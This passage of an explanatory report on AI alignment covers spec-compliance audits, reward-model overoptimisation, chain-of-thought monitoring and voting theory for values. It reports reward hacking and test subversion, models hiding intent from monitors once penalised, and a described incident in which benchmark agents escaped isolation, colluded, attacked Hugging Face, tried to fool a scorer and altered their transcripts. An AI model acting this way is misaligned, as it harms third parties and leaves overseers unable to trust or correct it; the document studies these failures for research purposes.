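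Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) ran a tougher test in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* They broke Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. They then used an AI agent to pressure models over several turns of conversation, and ran a second search for simpler failures. They also checked suspected violations against the spec.

| Model | Violation rate under its developer's spec |
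|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% |

Newer models did much better, though the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from training on the specs, better training in general, or models recognising the test. The remaining failures often involved agents taking irreversible actions, models inventing statistics, or users asking whether they were talking to an AI when a business had told the model to play a character.

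This is good news about verification, but it doesn't show whether the two documents are any good, because a model that perfectly followed a badly worded rule would have a violation rate of zero. Better compliance could even hide faults in a spec. If a developer trains all its models to apply an ambiguous rule in the same way, their responses will no longer differ, and a search like Zhang and colleagues' will no longer find the ambiguity.

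The percentages also depend on how finely researchers divide the text. OpenAI's spec yielded 46 statements in SpecEval, 197 in the constitution audit and 405 rules in VeriSpec, although these studies didn't all use the same version.

### Choosing a repair

These methods can give a developer a long list of possible defects. Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 requests that strongly divided OpenAI's models. If all five models fail on 5.1% of them, the developer has about 1,300 requests to investigate. Many will have the same cause, and some will come from flaws in the models themselves.

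The developer then has to decide how to fix each one. For the program with the missing bracket, OpenAI could let the model repair syntax errors, return the code unchanged, or point out the error in a comment. Someone who needs a working script would want the repair, but a teacher who had removed the bracket as an exercise would want it left alone. Xie and colleagues reported their five conflicts to the developers of the Model Spec, who responded positively and began to discuss them internally. Their paper leaves automated repair of such conflicts to future work, and an automated tool would also need some basis for deciding which user's needs to put first.

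*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave a case open, any choice the developer hasn't made falls to the people who rate a model's answers and the algorithms that train it. Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that the results look arbitrary rather than intentional or consistent.

Developers consult people as well as models. OpenAI said that an earlier version of its Model Spec drew on lessons from real-world use and on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. Some of their views led directly to changes. OpenAI could learn from real use which situations its rules didn't cover, and then learn from the participants what they wanted to happen in them.

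Once OpenAI has chosen a repair, it can add the new rule and rerun the disputed requests to check whether its models now agree. But agreement would show only that the rule is clear. Hardly anyone would want a rule that required models to refuse every question about medicine, yet it would produce almost perfect agreement.

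## Choosing a proxy and the pressure of optimisation

Even a clear, sensible rule can't train a model by itself. Training needs a score for every output, and a long run produces far more outputs than the people who wrote the rule could read. So they judge a sample and build something to score the rest.

For open-ended writing, that is usually a reward model. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a training program adjusts the reward model until its scores predict their choices. A common formula is

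chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. With a three-point lead, it predicts 95%. For code, the scorer is often a set of automated tests. Either kind of scorer can be accurate on the outputs its makers had in mind, but optimisation favours the outputs that score highest, which may be quite different from those.

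### How a high score can mislead

Suppose the retailer's model drafts *n* replies to a customer and the retailer sends the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n* sampling. If the score equals the reply's true quality plus a random error, the winning draft is probably better than average, but it probably also had an error that raised its score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

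If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

with quality and score both measured from their averages. When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real, so a reply that scores two points above average is on average one point better. The retailer gets less than the score promises, but a higher score still means a better reply, and there is never a reason to stop selecting.

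Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were better among those people compared, the reward model learns to reward length. Strong enough selection for high scores then produces answers longer than any people saw, and at some point the extra length stops helping while the score keeps rising.

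Both problems are forms of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Researchers call the problem of lucky errors *regressional* and the problem of unfamiliar extremes *extremal*. In the *causal* form, length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be long, so adding length doesn't itself improve an answer. In the *adversarial* form, the system manipulates its scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that later ones might be able to.

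### The curve for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. They described the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which here measures how far the probabilities of a model's answers after selection are from their probabilities without it.

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the divergence. Rank every answer the model might write by its score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n drafts lands below a point u only if all n drafts do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its probability density at u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draft. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers, and since the average of log u for the best of n drafts is −1/n,

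KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This grows slowly with the number of drafts, from 1.4 for ten to 5.9 for a thousand and about 10 for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later proved that the formula is an upper bound and can overstate the true divergence. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, selecting among its drafts changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero for any number of drafts.

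Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that true quality followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the average gain over an unselected answer, in standard deviations. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the scorer's errors pull it back down. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | d | True quality R |
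|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Quality peaks where d = α/2β, at about 43 drafts, but ten drafts already achieve over 90% of that gain. By about 180,000 drafts the gain has vanished, and the retailer would do just as well to send the first draft.

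A better scorer helps a lot. If β were 0.15, the peak would move from 43 drafts to about 180,000 and be twice as high. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β.

The curve also passed a proper test. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve fitted better:

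R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far. In this experiment, the penalty merely had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

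### Why the experimenters could see the peak

The retailer would see only the score, which keeps rising past 43 drafts, so it couldn't draw this curve. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had built a stand-in for the target.

The researchers used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on most of those comparisons. They then selected answers with a small model and checked them with the gold one. The gold model was right by definition, and it could score any number of answers at little cost. Access to the writing model's weights would not have replaced it, because those weights don't record the score the gold model would give each answer.

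A developer without a gold model can have people rate replies chosen from 10, 43 and 1,000 drafts. She can generate these replies easily, so rerunning the model does help her look for the peak. But in the example above, quality at 1,000 drafts is only 0.17 standard deviations below the peak. Even with perfect raters, she would need roughly 500 ratings for each number of drafts to detect such a small difference reliably. Gao and colleagues used a gold model because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive.

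People's ratings can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because the people judging it preferred what looked like success. The experiment with the gold model leaves out this second gap, and Gao and colleagues call this omission its main limitation.

### What later studies changed

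The 2022 study used models from the GPT-3 family, so its exact numbers are out of date, but the general pattern has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. This study also needed a stand-in for the target, and used GPT-4's judgements.

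However, optimising a proxy doesn't necessarily reduce true quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a scorer that rates every answer ten points too high is badly wrong but still picks the best one. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possibilities: true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem shows only that quality changes direction at most once, under certain conditions. A developer can't tell whether to stop optimising unless she knows which of the four possibilities applies to her scorer.

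Khalaf and colleagues also offer a method for finding the best stopping point. It needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, but not access to the model's weights. They suggest getting the scores from a stronger AI judge or a more expensive reward model, which helps only to the extent that the judge or reward model agrees with the people concerned.

Another common remedy is to combine several reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. This may be because reward models that learned from similar data share some of their mistakes, as do copies of one model reviewing each other's work.

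The most useful later result concerns how much people have to say. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from optimisation when a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K:

gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of K and log M)

Once K exceeds log M, the number of comparisons limits the gain, so more optimisation can't help. The derivation assumes that the qualities of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve.

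Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak quality closely followed √log M, with an R² of 0.992 for their smallest reward model (1 would be a perfect fit). A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is less certain than the strongly diminishing returns. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons if the gain is proportional to √log M, or a million if it is proportional to log M.

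A thousand copies of a model can write a thousand times as many answers, but they don't increase M or give the developer any more information about which answers people prefer. Aouad and colleagues left a test with real human preferences to future work, so this limit also relies on a model in place of people.

### When rerunning a model makes a bad score worse

Best-of-n means running a model several times and keeping the run with the best score. Being able to rerun a model easily helps a tester find rare failures, but it can also lead a developer to unknowingly select runs that her scorer wrongly rates highly.

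Khalaf and colleagues showed how quickly this can happen, using a scorer that was perfect for 95% of answers and misleading only for its top 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. Checking a random sample of answers would reveal very little wrong. But the highest-scoring of 50 drafts has about a 92% chance of being in the misleading top 5%, by the same arithmetic as for finding a rare failure. Starting at about 50 drafts, a selection method that sometimes passed over the highest score produced answers about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n.

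When an AI system is run 50 times, one output may score highest only because of a fault in the scorer. A tester who reads that output can report the fault, but a developer's program that picks the highest-scoring output will send it to a customer.

Selection can also happen through prompts. Wahi describes a system whose developers revised its instructions to improve an AI judge's rating of its explanations. One revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored more highly, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. This single case, from Wahi's own earlier work, shows that a developer can over-optimise a score without changing the weights, but not how common the problem is. The new instructions apply to every later request, whereas best-of-n chooses afresh each time.

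An evaluation stays more useful if developers don't use it to choose between versions of a system. If a developer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best test score, she needs a different test to find out how good that prompt is. She still has to decide what the second test should measure.

### Monitoring what a model writes as it reasons

Access can also help a developer catch a model exploiting its score. For example, a second model can read the first one's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used this method to look for reward hacking in programming tasks. They found that reading the reasoning can work far better than looking only at actions and outputs, and that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could effectively monitor a stronger one.

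The misbehaviour included subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. When a model plans to make a test pass without fixing the program, it often writes the plan down. The monitor can then detect the plan from a single sentence, whereas an engineer might have to work it out from hundreds of lines of code.

It is tempting to put the monitor's verdict into the reward, so that training also discourages cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at some task passes 40% of the time, cheating always passes, and a pass earns one point. If the developer deducts a point whenever the monitor finds evidence of cheating, the average rewards are:

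| Behaviour | Reward for passing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheating, described in the reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, not described | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Honesty now scores higher than open cheating, as the developer intended, but hidden cheating scores higher than both. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a similar result from real training. Penalising the "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent. The monitor had become another proxy, and the developers were less able to detect the misbehaviour.

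*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that reasoning can become misleading even when nobody trains against a monitor. Training on the task reward alone sharply reduced the monitor's accuracy on sets of maths and formal proof problems. Adding the monitor to the reward slowed the growth of cheating but did not prevent it, and the model's reasoning became harder to monitor earlier in training.

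The same study had some success with another reward, based on an estimate of how much the reasoning reveals about the output. With this addition, cheating never appeared on the maths problems and was much less common on the formal proofs. Before the researchers rewarded the estimate, it had risen and fallen with the monitor's accuracy. The monitor still worked in these experiments after the change, but the estimate no longer tracked its accuracy, so a developer could not use the estimate to check the monitor.

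Training against a monitor doesn't always fail. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on monitors that read activations instead of text. Some settings produced honest models and others produced models that evaded the detector, depending on how good the detector was, how strong the penalty for being detected was, and how far training let the model drift. The outcome in the invented example also depends on whether the model ever cheats without describing it, because training can only reinforce what the model does. But a developer who sees only that the monitor has stopped flagging anything can't tell whether the model is honest or evading detection.

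OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argues that this weakness makes monitoring more reliable, since a model that can't control what it writes will find it hard to mislead a monitor on purpose. This is less reassuring about training, which can change how a model reasons whether or not the model could do so deliberately. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that written reasoning may stop being useful if training methods, data or scale change, and propose evaluations to track its usefulness.

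The obvious policy is to use the monitor for detection and keep it out of the reward. This makes the optimisation pressure much weaker but doesn't remove it. A developer who changes the training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, and stops when it no longer raises one, is still selecting for a model that doesn't trigger the monitor, though over a handful of attempts instead of millions.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

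Sometimes the score is wrong because it rejects good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, in which automated tests decide whether a model's fix is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, both because of the flawed tests and because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found faulty tests in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it audited in 2026.

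In the first audit, repeated runs showed people which problems to check. If capable models keep failing the same problem, either the problem is very hard or the test is wrong. The failures look the same in the records either way, so people still had to read each problem and decide whether the test required something the problem didn't specify.

An audit that starts from failures will mostly find tests that reject correct work. It can miss tests that accept bad work, because these produce passes, which attract less attention. These lenient tests may matter more for training, because a model can earn a reward from them without solving the problem.

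### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Hundreds of them ended up attacking a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, partly because some agents had no legitimate way to achieve the score.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI.

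The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. They included these targets unintentionally, as it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is enough to break in. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for another way to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

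According to METR, the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. Much of their effort went into fooling this check, but OpenAI hadn't set one up, and the agents already had answers that would have passed. Their behaviour is close to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law that Gao and colleagues had expected from more capable systems.

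### What 1,300 transcripts could establish

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, so they could see much that outsiders could only have guessed. Agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, often because they expected it to help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

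The investigators also checked how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

But the records weren't entirely reliable. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every alteration the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The agents showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, even while they looked for ways to alter the record of their actions. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning. If so, that would be a reason to keep monitors out of the reward.

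Nobody could read all of this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it gave a misleading account on purpose.

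METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The broad findings are still fairly solid, because they draw on both messages and transcripts. A claim that depends on one agent's summary of one transcript deserves more caution.

The investigators also couldn't replay the runs, because after the attack OpenAI had deactivated and restricted access to the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. With that model, they might have given the same agents possible tasks and seen how many still cheated, which would have been good evidence of how far the impossible tasks caused the behaviour. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or what OpenAI should do about it.

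### How to score an impossible task

Even with better records and a working copy of the model, OpenAI would have had to decide what score to give an agent for a task it can't do.

If 35% of the tasks are impossible and only a successful break-in counts, a perfect agent that follows the rules scores 65%. On an impossible task, an agent that stops and correctly reports that the task is impossible gets the same score as one that never tried. A score of 80% would be proof of cheating, but someone who didn't know the 35% figure might take it for excellent work.

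If OpenAI gave credit for reporting that a task is impossible, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a typical task would do better to call every task impossible without trying, since it would be right 35% of the time. Requiring a convincing argument would help if somebody could check it. But the benchmark's creators had already found it hard to tell which tasks were possible, which is also why they couldn't remove the impossible ones.

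Another option is to ignore the result whenever an agent breaks the rules. Attacking another company is easy to judge. Asking a neighbouring agent for help is harder, because the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, as one researcher told METR. The transcripts show which agents asked for help and what they wrote, but whether to ignore their results depends on whether OpenAI wanted to measure what one agent can do alone or what a group can do together.

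## Disagreement over values

Whether a benchmark should measure one agent or a group mostly concerns OpenAI, but a refund policy affects customers, staff and owners. They may want different things even if they all know exactly what the refund agent does.

### Disagreements that a test can settle

Suppose two managers oppose the hardship rule. The first expects customers to invent sad stories. The second thinks it would be unfair to hold only some customers to the 30-day limit when all of them accepted it. The retailer investigates 200 hardship claims and finds four were false. The first manager may well change her mind, but the second has no reason to, because he never thought customers were lying.

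Asking each manager what finding would change their mind can help tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. If they can name one, access to the agent may help produce it. Most real disagreements mix the two kinds, and people sometimes defend a position with factual claims that aren't their real reason for holding it.

The usual way of training a reward model doesn't separate differences in values from errors. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method fits a tradition that treats people's judgments as noisy estimates of a common truth. That works for guessing the weight of a parcel, where combining many guesses cancels out some of the errors. But a manager whose values differ from his colleagues' isn't making a bad estimate of something that they estimate better.

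### What it means when raters disagree

Suppose 70% of raters choose reply A over reply B. Two raters chosen at random will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The raters may all want the same thing but each pick the wrong reply 30% of the time, or 70% may firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B.

The retailer could find out whether the disagreement came from random error or settled opinion by asking the same raters again after they had forgotten their first answers. If it was random error, they would contradict themselves 42% of the time, and if it was settled opinion, they never would. Real raters probably fall in between. A disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence of a conflict over values unless someone has also measured how consistent each rater is.

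A reward model loses this information. By the formula in the previous section, it would learn to score A about 0.85 points above B whether the other 30% had made a mistake or held a different view.

Written principles don't settle disagreements over values, because raters still have to decide which principle comes first. If a user asks for a former colleague's new address, one rater may put helpfulness first and another privacy. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this leeway *alignment discretion* and compares raters to judges, who also have to apply abstract principles that conflict. It examines two human preference datasets, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, to find how raters implicitly prioritized principles. This makes the raters' priorities easier to see, but a developer still has to decide whether to keep them.

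### Six targets for one person

Even one person's wishes can conflict. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. Suppose a manager tells the refund agent to refuse every late request.

| Target | What the agent follows | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her words | Refuse everyone, even if the retailer caused the delay |
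| Expressed intentions | What she meant | Make an exception if the retailer caused the delay |
| Revealed preferences | What her past behaviour suggests | Refund customers who shout, because she always gave in to them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Refund more people, because refused customers rarely come back |
| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Apply whichever rule leads to the fewest appeals, because she is exhausted |
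| Values | What it ought to do, by her moral beliefs or her society's | Refund people in hardship |

Gabriel finds problems with aligning AI to people's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests. Following instructions literally can have results the person didn't want, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold and could no longer eat. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. People's behaviour can reveal preferences that hurt themselves or others, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want too little. Behaviour also reveals little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. Even a well-informed person can prefer to do harm. Stealing can be in a person's interest even though they aren't entitled to do it.

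Gabriel therefore favours principles based on people's values, partly because these can combine the other targets. For example, a principle might let the manager direct the agent as she likes unless this harms somebody else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. The paper defines values as criteria that people use when they choose, and that aren't merely a means to something else. A developer could ask people about these criteria, which makes values easier to collect but doesn't explain why they should take priority over the manager's instructions.

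Even perfect access to the manager's brain could only reveal all six of her answers, and the retailer would still have to choose one.

The choice of values may also depend on how developers build the system. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a total reward, which resembles the utilitarian aim of creating the most happiness. It is less clear how to use reinforcement learning to make a system respect rights, which forbid some actions however much good they would do. Gabriel presented this link as a possibility in 2020, but it is a reason to think about values before choosing a training method.

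### Three groups and no winning rule

Now suppose the retailer asks 100 people to rank three rules: the strict rule, the hardship rule and refunds for everyone.

| Group | People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance staff | 40 | Strict | Hardship | Everyone |
| Customer advisers | 35 | Hardship | Everyone | Strict |
| Shop staff | 25 | Everyone | Strict | Hardship |

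The finance staff want to spend as little as possible. The advisers care most about customers in trouble, and would rather give too many refunds than too few. The shop staff don't want to judge whose hardship is serious enough for a refund, so they would rather refund everybody or nobody.

A majority opposes every one of these rules:

- The strict rule beats the hardship rule by 65 to 35.
- The hardship rule beats refunds for everyone by 75 to 25.
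- Refunds for everyone beat the strict rule by 60 to 40.

Two votes in a row would produce a winner, but whoever sets the order could choose the result. If the first vote is between the strict rule and the hardship rule, the strict rule wins and then loses to refunds for everyone. If it is between the hardship rule and refunds for everyone, the strict rule wins the second vote. If it is between refunds for everyone and the strict rule, the hardship rule wins the second vote.

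This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the retailer knows all 100 rankings, so better information about people's preferences wouldn't help. But disagreement doesn't always produce a cycle. If the shop staff had ranked the hardship rule second instead of last, it would have beaten both of the others.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1951 that a cleverer way of counting can't entirely avoid such problems. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. No method of combining their rankings into one consistent group ranking can always meet all of these conditions:

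- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Pairwise majority voting meets all three, but it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking, as the cycle shows. The *Borda count* always produces one, because it gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking and adds them up. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the hardship rule gets 110 points, the strict rule 105 and refunds for everyone 85.

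However, the Borda count breaks the second condition. Suppose the owners rule out refunding all 300 late requests because, at £50 each, it would cost £15,000. With only two rules left, the strict rule wins by 65 to 35. The order of the top two has changed, although nobody changed their mind about either rule.

Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone, and many groups have rankings that can be combined without violating any of its conditions. When the conditions do conflict, someone has to decide which one to give up.

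### The voting method inside a reward model

A developer who trains a reward model on many people's comparisons is using a voting method. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the standard training formula is known to rank options in the same order as the Borda count, a points-based voting method, if the model can give each option any score and people compare every pair equally often. Under those conditions, a model trained on comparisons from the retailer's 100 people would put the hardship rule first, although 65 of them prefer the strict rule. That result may be reasonable, but nobody at the retailer decided to count points instead of majorities.

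Reward models usually can't give every option any score they like. They have to score new answers by their features, and this can break even simpler conditions. Ge and colleagues studied models that multiply each feature of an answer by a weight and add up the results. They tested two conditions, or *axioms*:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
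- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's choices between pairs form a consistent ranking, the scores follow that ranking.

They proved that the standard training method can violate both, and so can a broad family of similar methods.

Hollender and Kraiczy use an example with only one person to explain how a method can overrule a unanimous group. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, the person's true score for a reply is 0.1 × feature 1 + feature 2.

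| Reply | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Person's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The model learns from only one person, who prefers C to B. But A differs greatly from the other two on feature 1, while B and C hardly differ at all. If the overall size of the weights is capped, training puts nearly all the weight on feature 1, because this gets both comparisons with A right by a wide margin. The model then scores B above C, contrary to the person's preference.

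When people disagree about a comparison, the weights can stay small without an explicit cap, because a large score difference incurs a heavy penalty from one side or the other.

These proofs show that violations can happen, but not how often. Hollender and Kraiczy found that Pareto optimality can still fail for more complicated formulas and for small neural networks, though it holds when a model can give each answer any score. A reward model built on a large language model is much more flexible than the models in the proofs, so the proofs are only weak evidence about how it would behave.

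Researchers have also found fixes. Ge and colleagues designed a different method that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than the standard method and can handle real preference data, including cyclic preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the standard kind of training but changed the data. In an idealised setting where the comparisons are equally long and spread evenly in every direction, this restored Pareto optimality, but majority consistency could still fail.

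Access helps with that last repair, since a developer can have copies of a model write as many pairs of answers as she needs and choose an even spread. People still have to compare the answers in each pair. None of this gives the retailer a majority ranking to follow, because its 100 people don't have one.

### How access can change the argument

The retailer can at least replay the same 1,000 requests under each rule and let the groups read the decisions before they vote. Suppose the shop staff learn from the replays that the agent would judge hardship claims, so they would never have to. They might move the hardship rule up to second place, and it would then win. The replays would have corrected a mistaken belief that caused part of the conflict.

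Copying lets the retailer train one agent for each viewpoint. The finance staff might find that their strict agent refuses refunds to people whose parcels the retailer sent late, and decide they want a less strict rule. The retailer could keep all three copies for some questions. If the groups disagree only about how formal the agent's emails to them should be, each group can have its own version. This doesn't work for refunds, since a customer either gets the money or doesn't, and all refunds come from the same budget.

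An AI system can also suggest options that nobody had considered. Suppose it proposes store credit for all late requests, and every group ranks this second, behind its own favourite. Store credit then beats the strict rule by 60 to 40, the hardship rule by 65 to 35 and refunds for everyone by 75 to 25. Adding this fourth option resolves the cycle without changing anyone's opinion of the other three. This is probably the strongest argument for using AI in such disputes, though not every dispute has such a compromise, and people still have to say they would accept it.

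It would be quicker to have copies of a model negotiate as the finance staff, the advisers and the shop staff, and this could help the retailer find compromises worth proposing. But if the model is wrong about what shop staff care about, a thousand copies will probably share the mistake. Even an accurate simulation only predicts what people would accept, and a shop worker might reasonably object that nobody asked her.

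Contractualists judge a rule by whether the people it affects could agree to it. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues apply this test to AI systems whose decisions affect people with different goals and values. An agent that handles thousands of requests a day can't consult everyone affected by each one, so it would have to estimate what they would agree to. Real agreements could then serve as a check on its estimates.

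### Who gets a vote

All 100 of the retailer's voters were employees. The hardship rule might have won easily if the retailer had also asked 100 customers, and the strict rule might have won if it had asked shareholders. The agent's weights and records don't show who should have had a vote.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes disagreement over values using economists' terms for delegation. A *principal* is someone who gives a task to an agent, and LaCroix also counts people whom an AI system affects. Systems can go wrong because their objectives are badly specified, because people lack information about them, or because their principals want different things. Fixing one of these problems doesn't guarantee that the others are fixed. LaCroix points out that a system could be transparent and perform almost perfectly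 yet serve one group at the expense of the rest. Weight access and replay mostly help with the lack of information. People can use them to find out which group is losing out, but not to decide whether it should.

Engineering definitions also leave open whose needs count. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus* defines validation as ensuring that a specification and the finished system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". A strict refund agent could meet the developer's needs but not the user's, and the "or" leaves it unclear whether that agent would pass validation.

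*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same question about products that give users what their clicks suggest they want. It notes that people may click on things that don't benefit them, and that serving users' preferences can harm others, for instance by spreading misinformation. Logs can show a company exactly what its users clicked on, but the people harmed by the misinformation may not be users.

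### Choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance

Developers can also consult the public, but people tend to prefer rules that benefit them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment to deal with this, the *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it.

A team of philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers applied this to AI in five studies with 2,508 participants in total. *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, a Nautilus article by members of the team, presents the studies as a proof of concept for a way of gathering people's considered views. The studies were meant to test the procedure, not to hold a vote on the rules for any particular AI system.

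At the retailer, someone behind the veil wouldn't know whether she was a customer who had just lost her job, a customer who would pay higher prices to fund the refunds, or an owner. She couldn't favour herself, so her choice would be better evidence of what she considers fair. But the veil hides only her position. If she believes people should keep to the terms they agreed to, she may choose the strict rule whoever she turns out to be, while someone who puts need first may still choose the hardship rule.

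Whoever runs such a study also has to decide whom to invite, which principles to offer, and what to do if the participants are split. They have to decide whether to use the veil at all, since some people think those with the most at stake should speak from their own experience. OpenAI faced similar choices in its pilot studies with the public, and also decided which of the participants' proposals to adopt.

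### The case for a fair process

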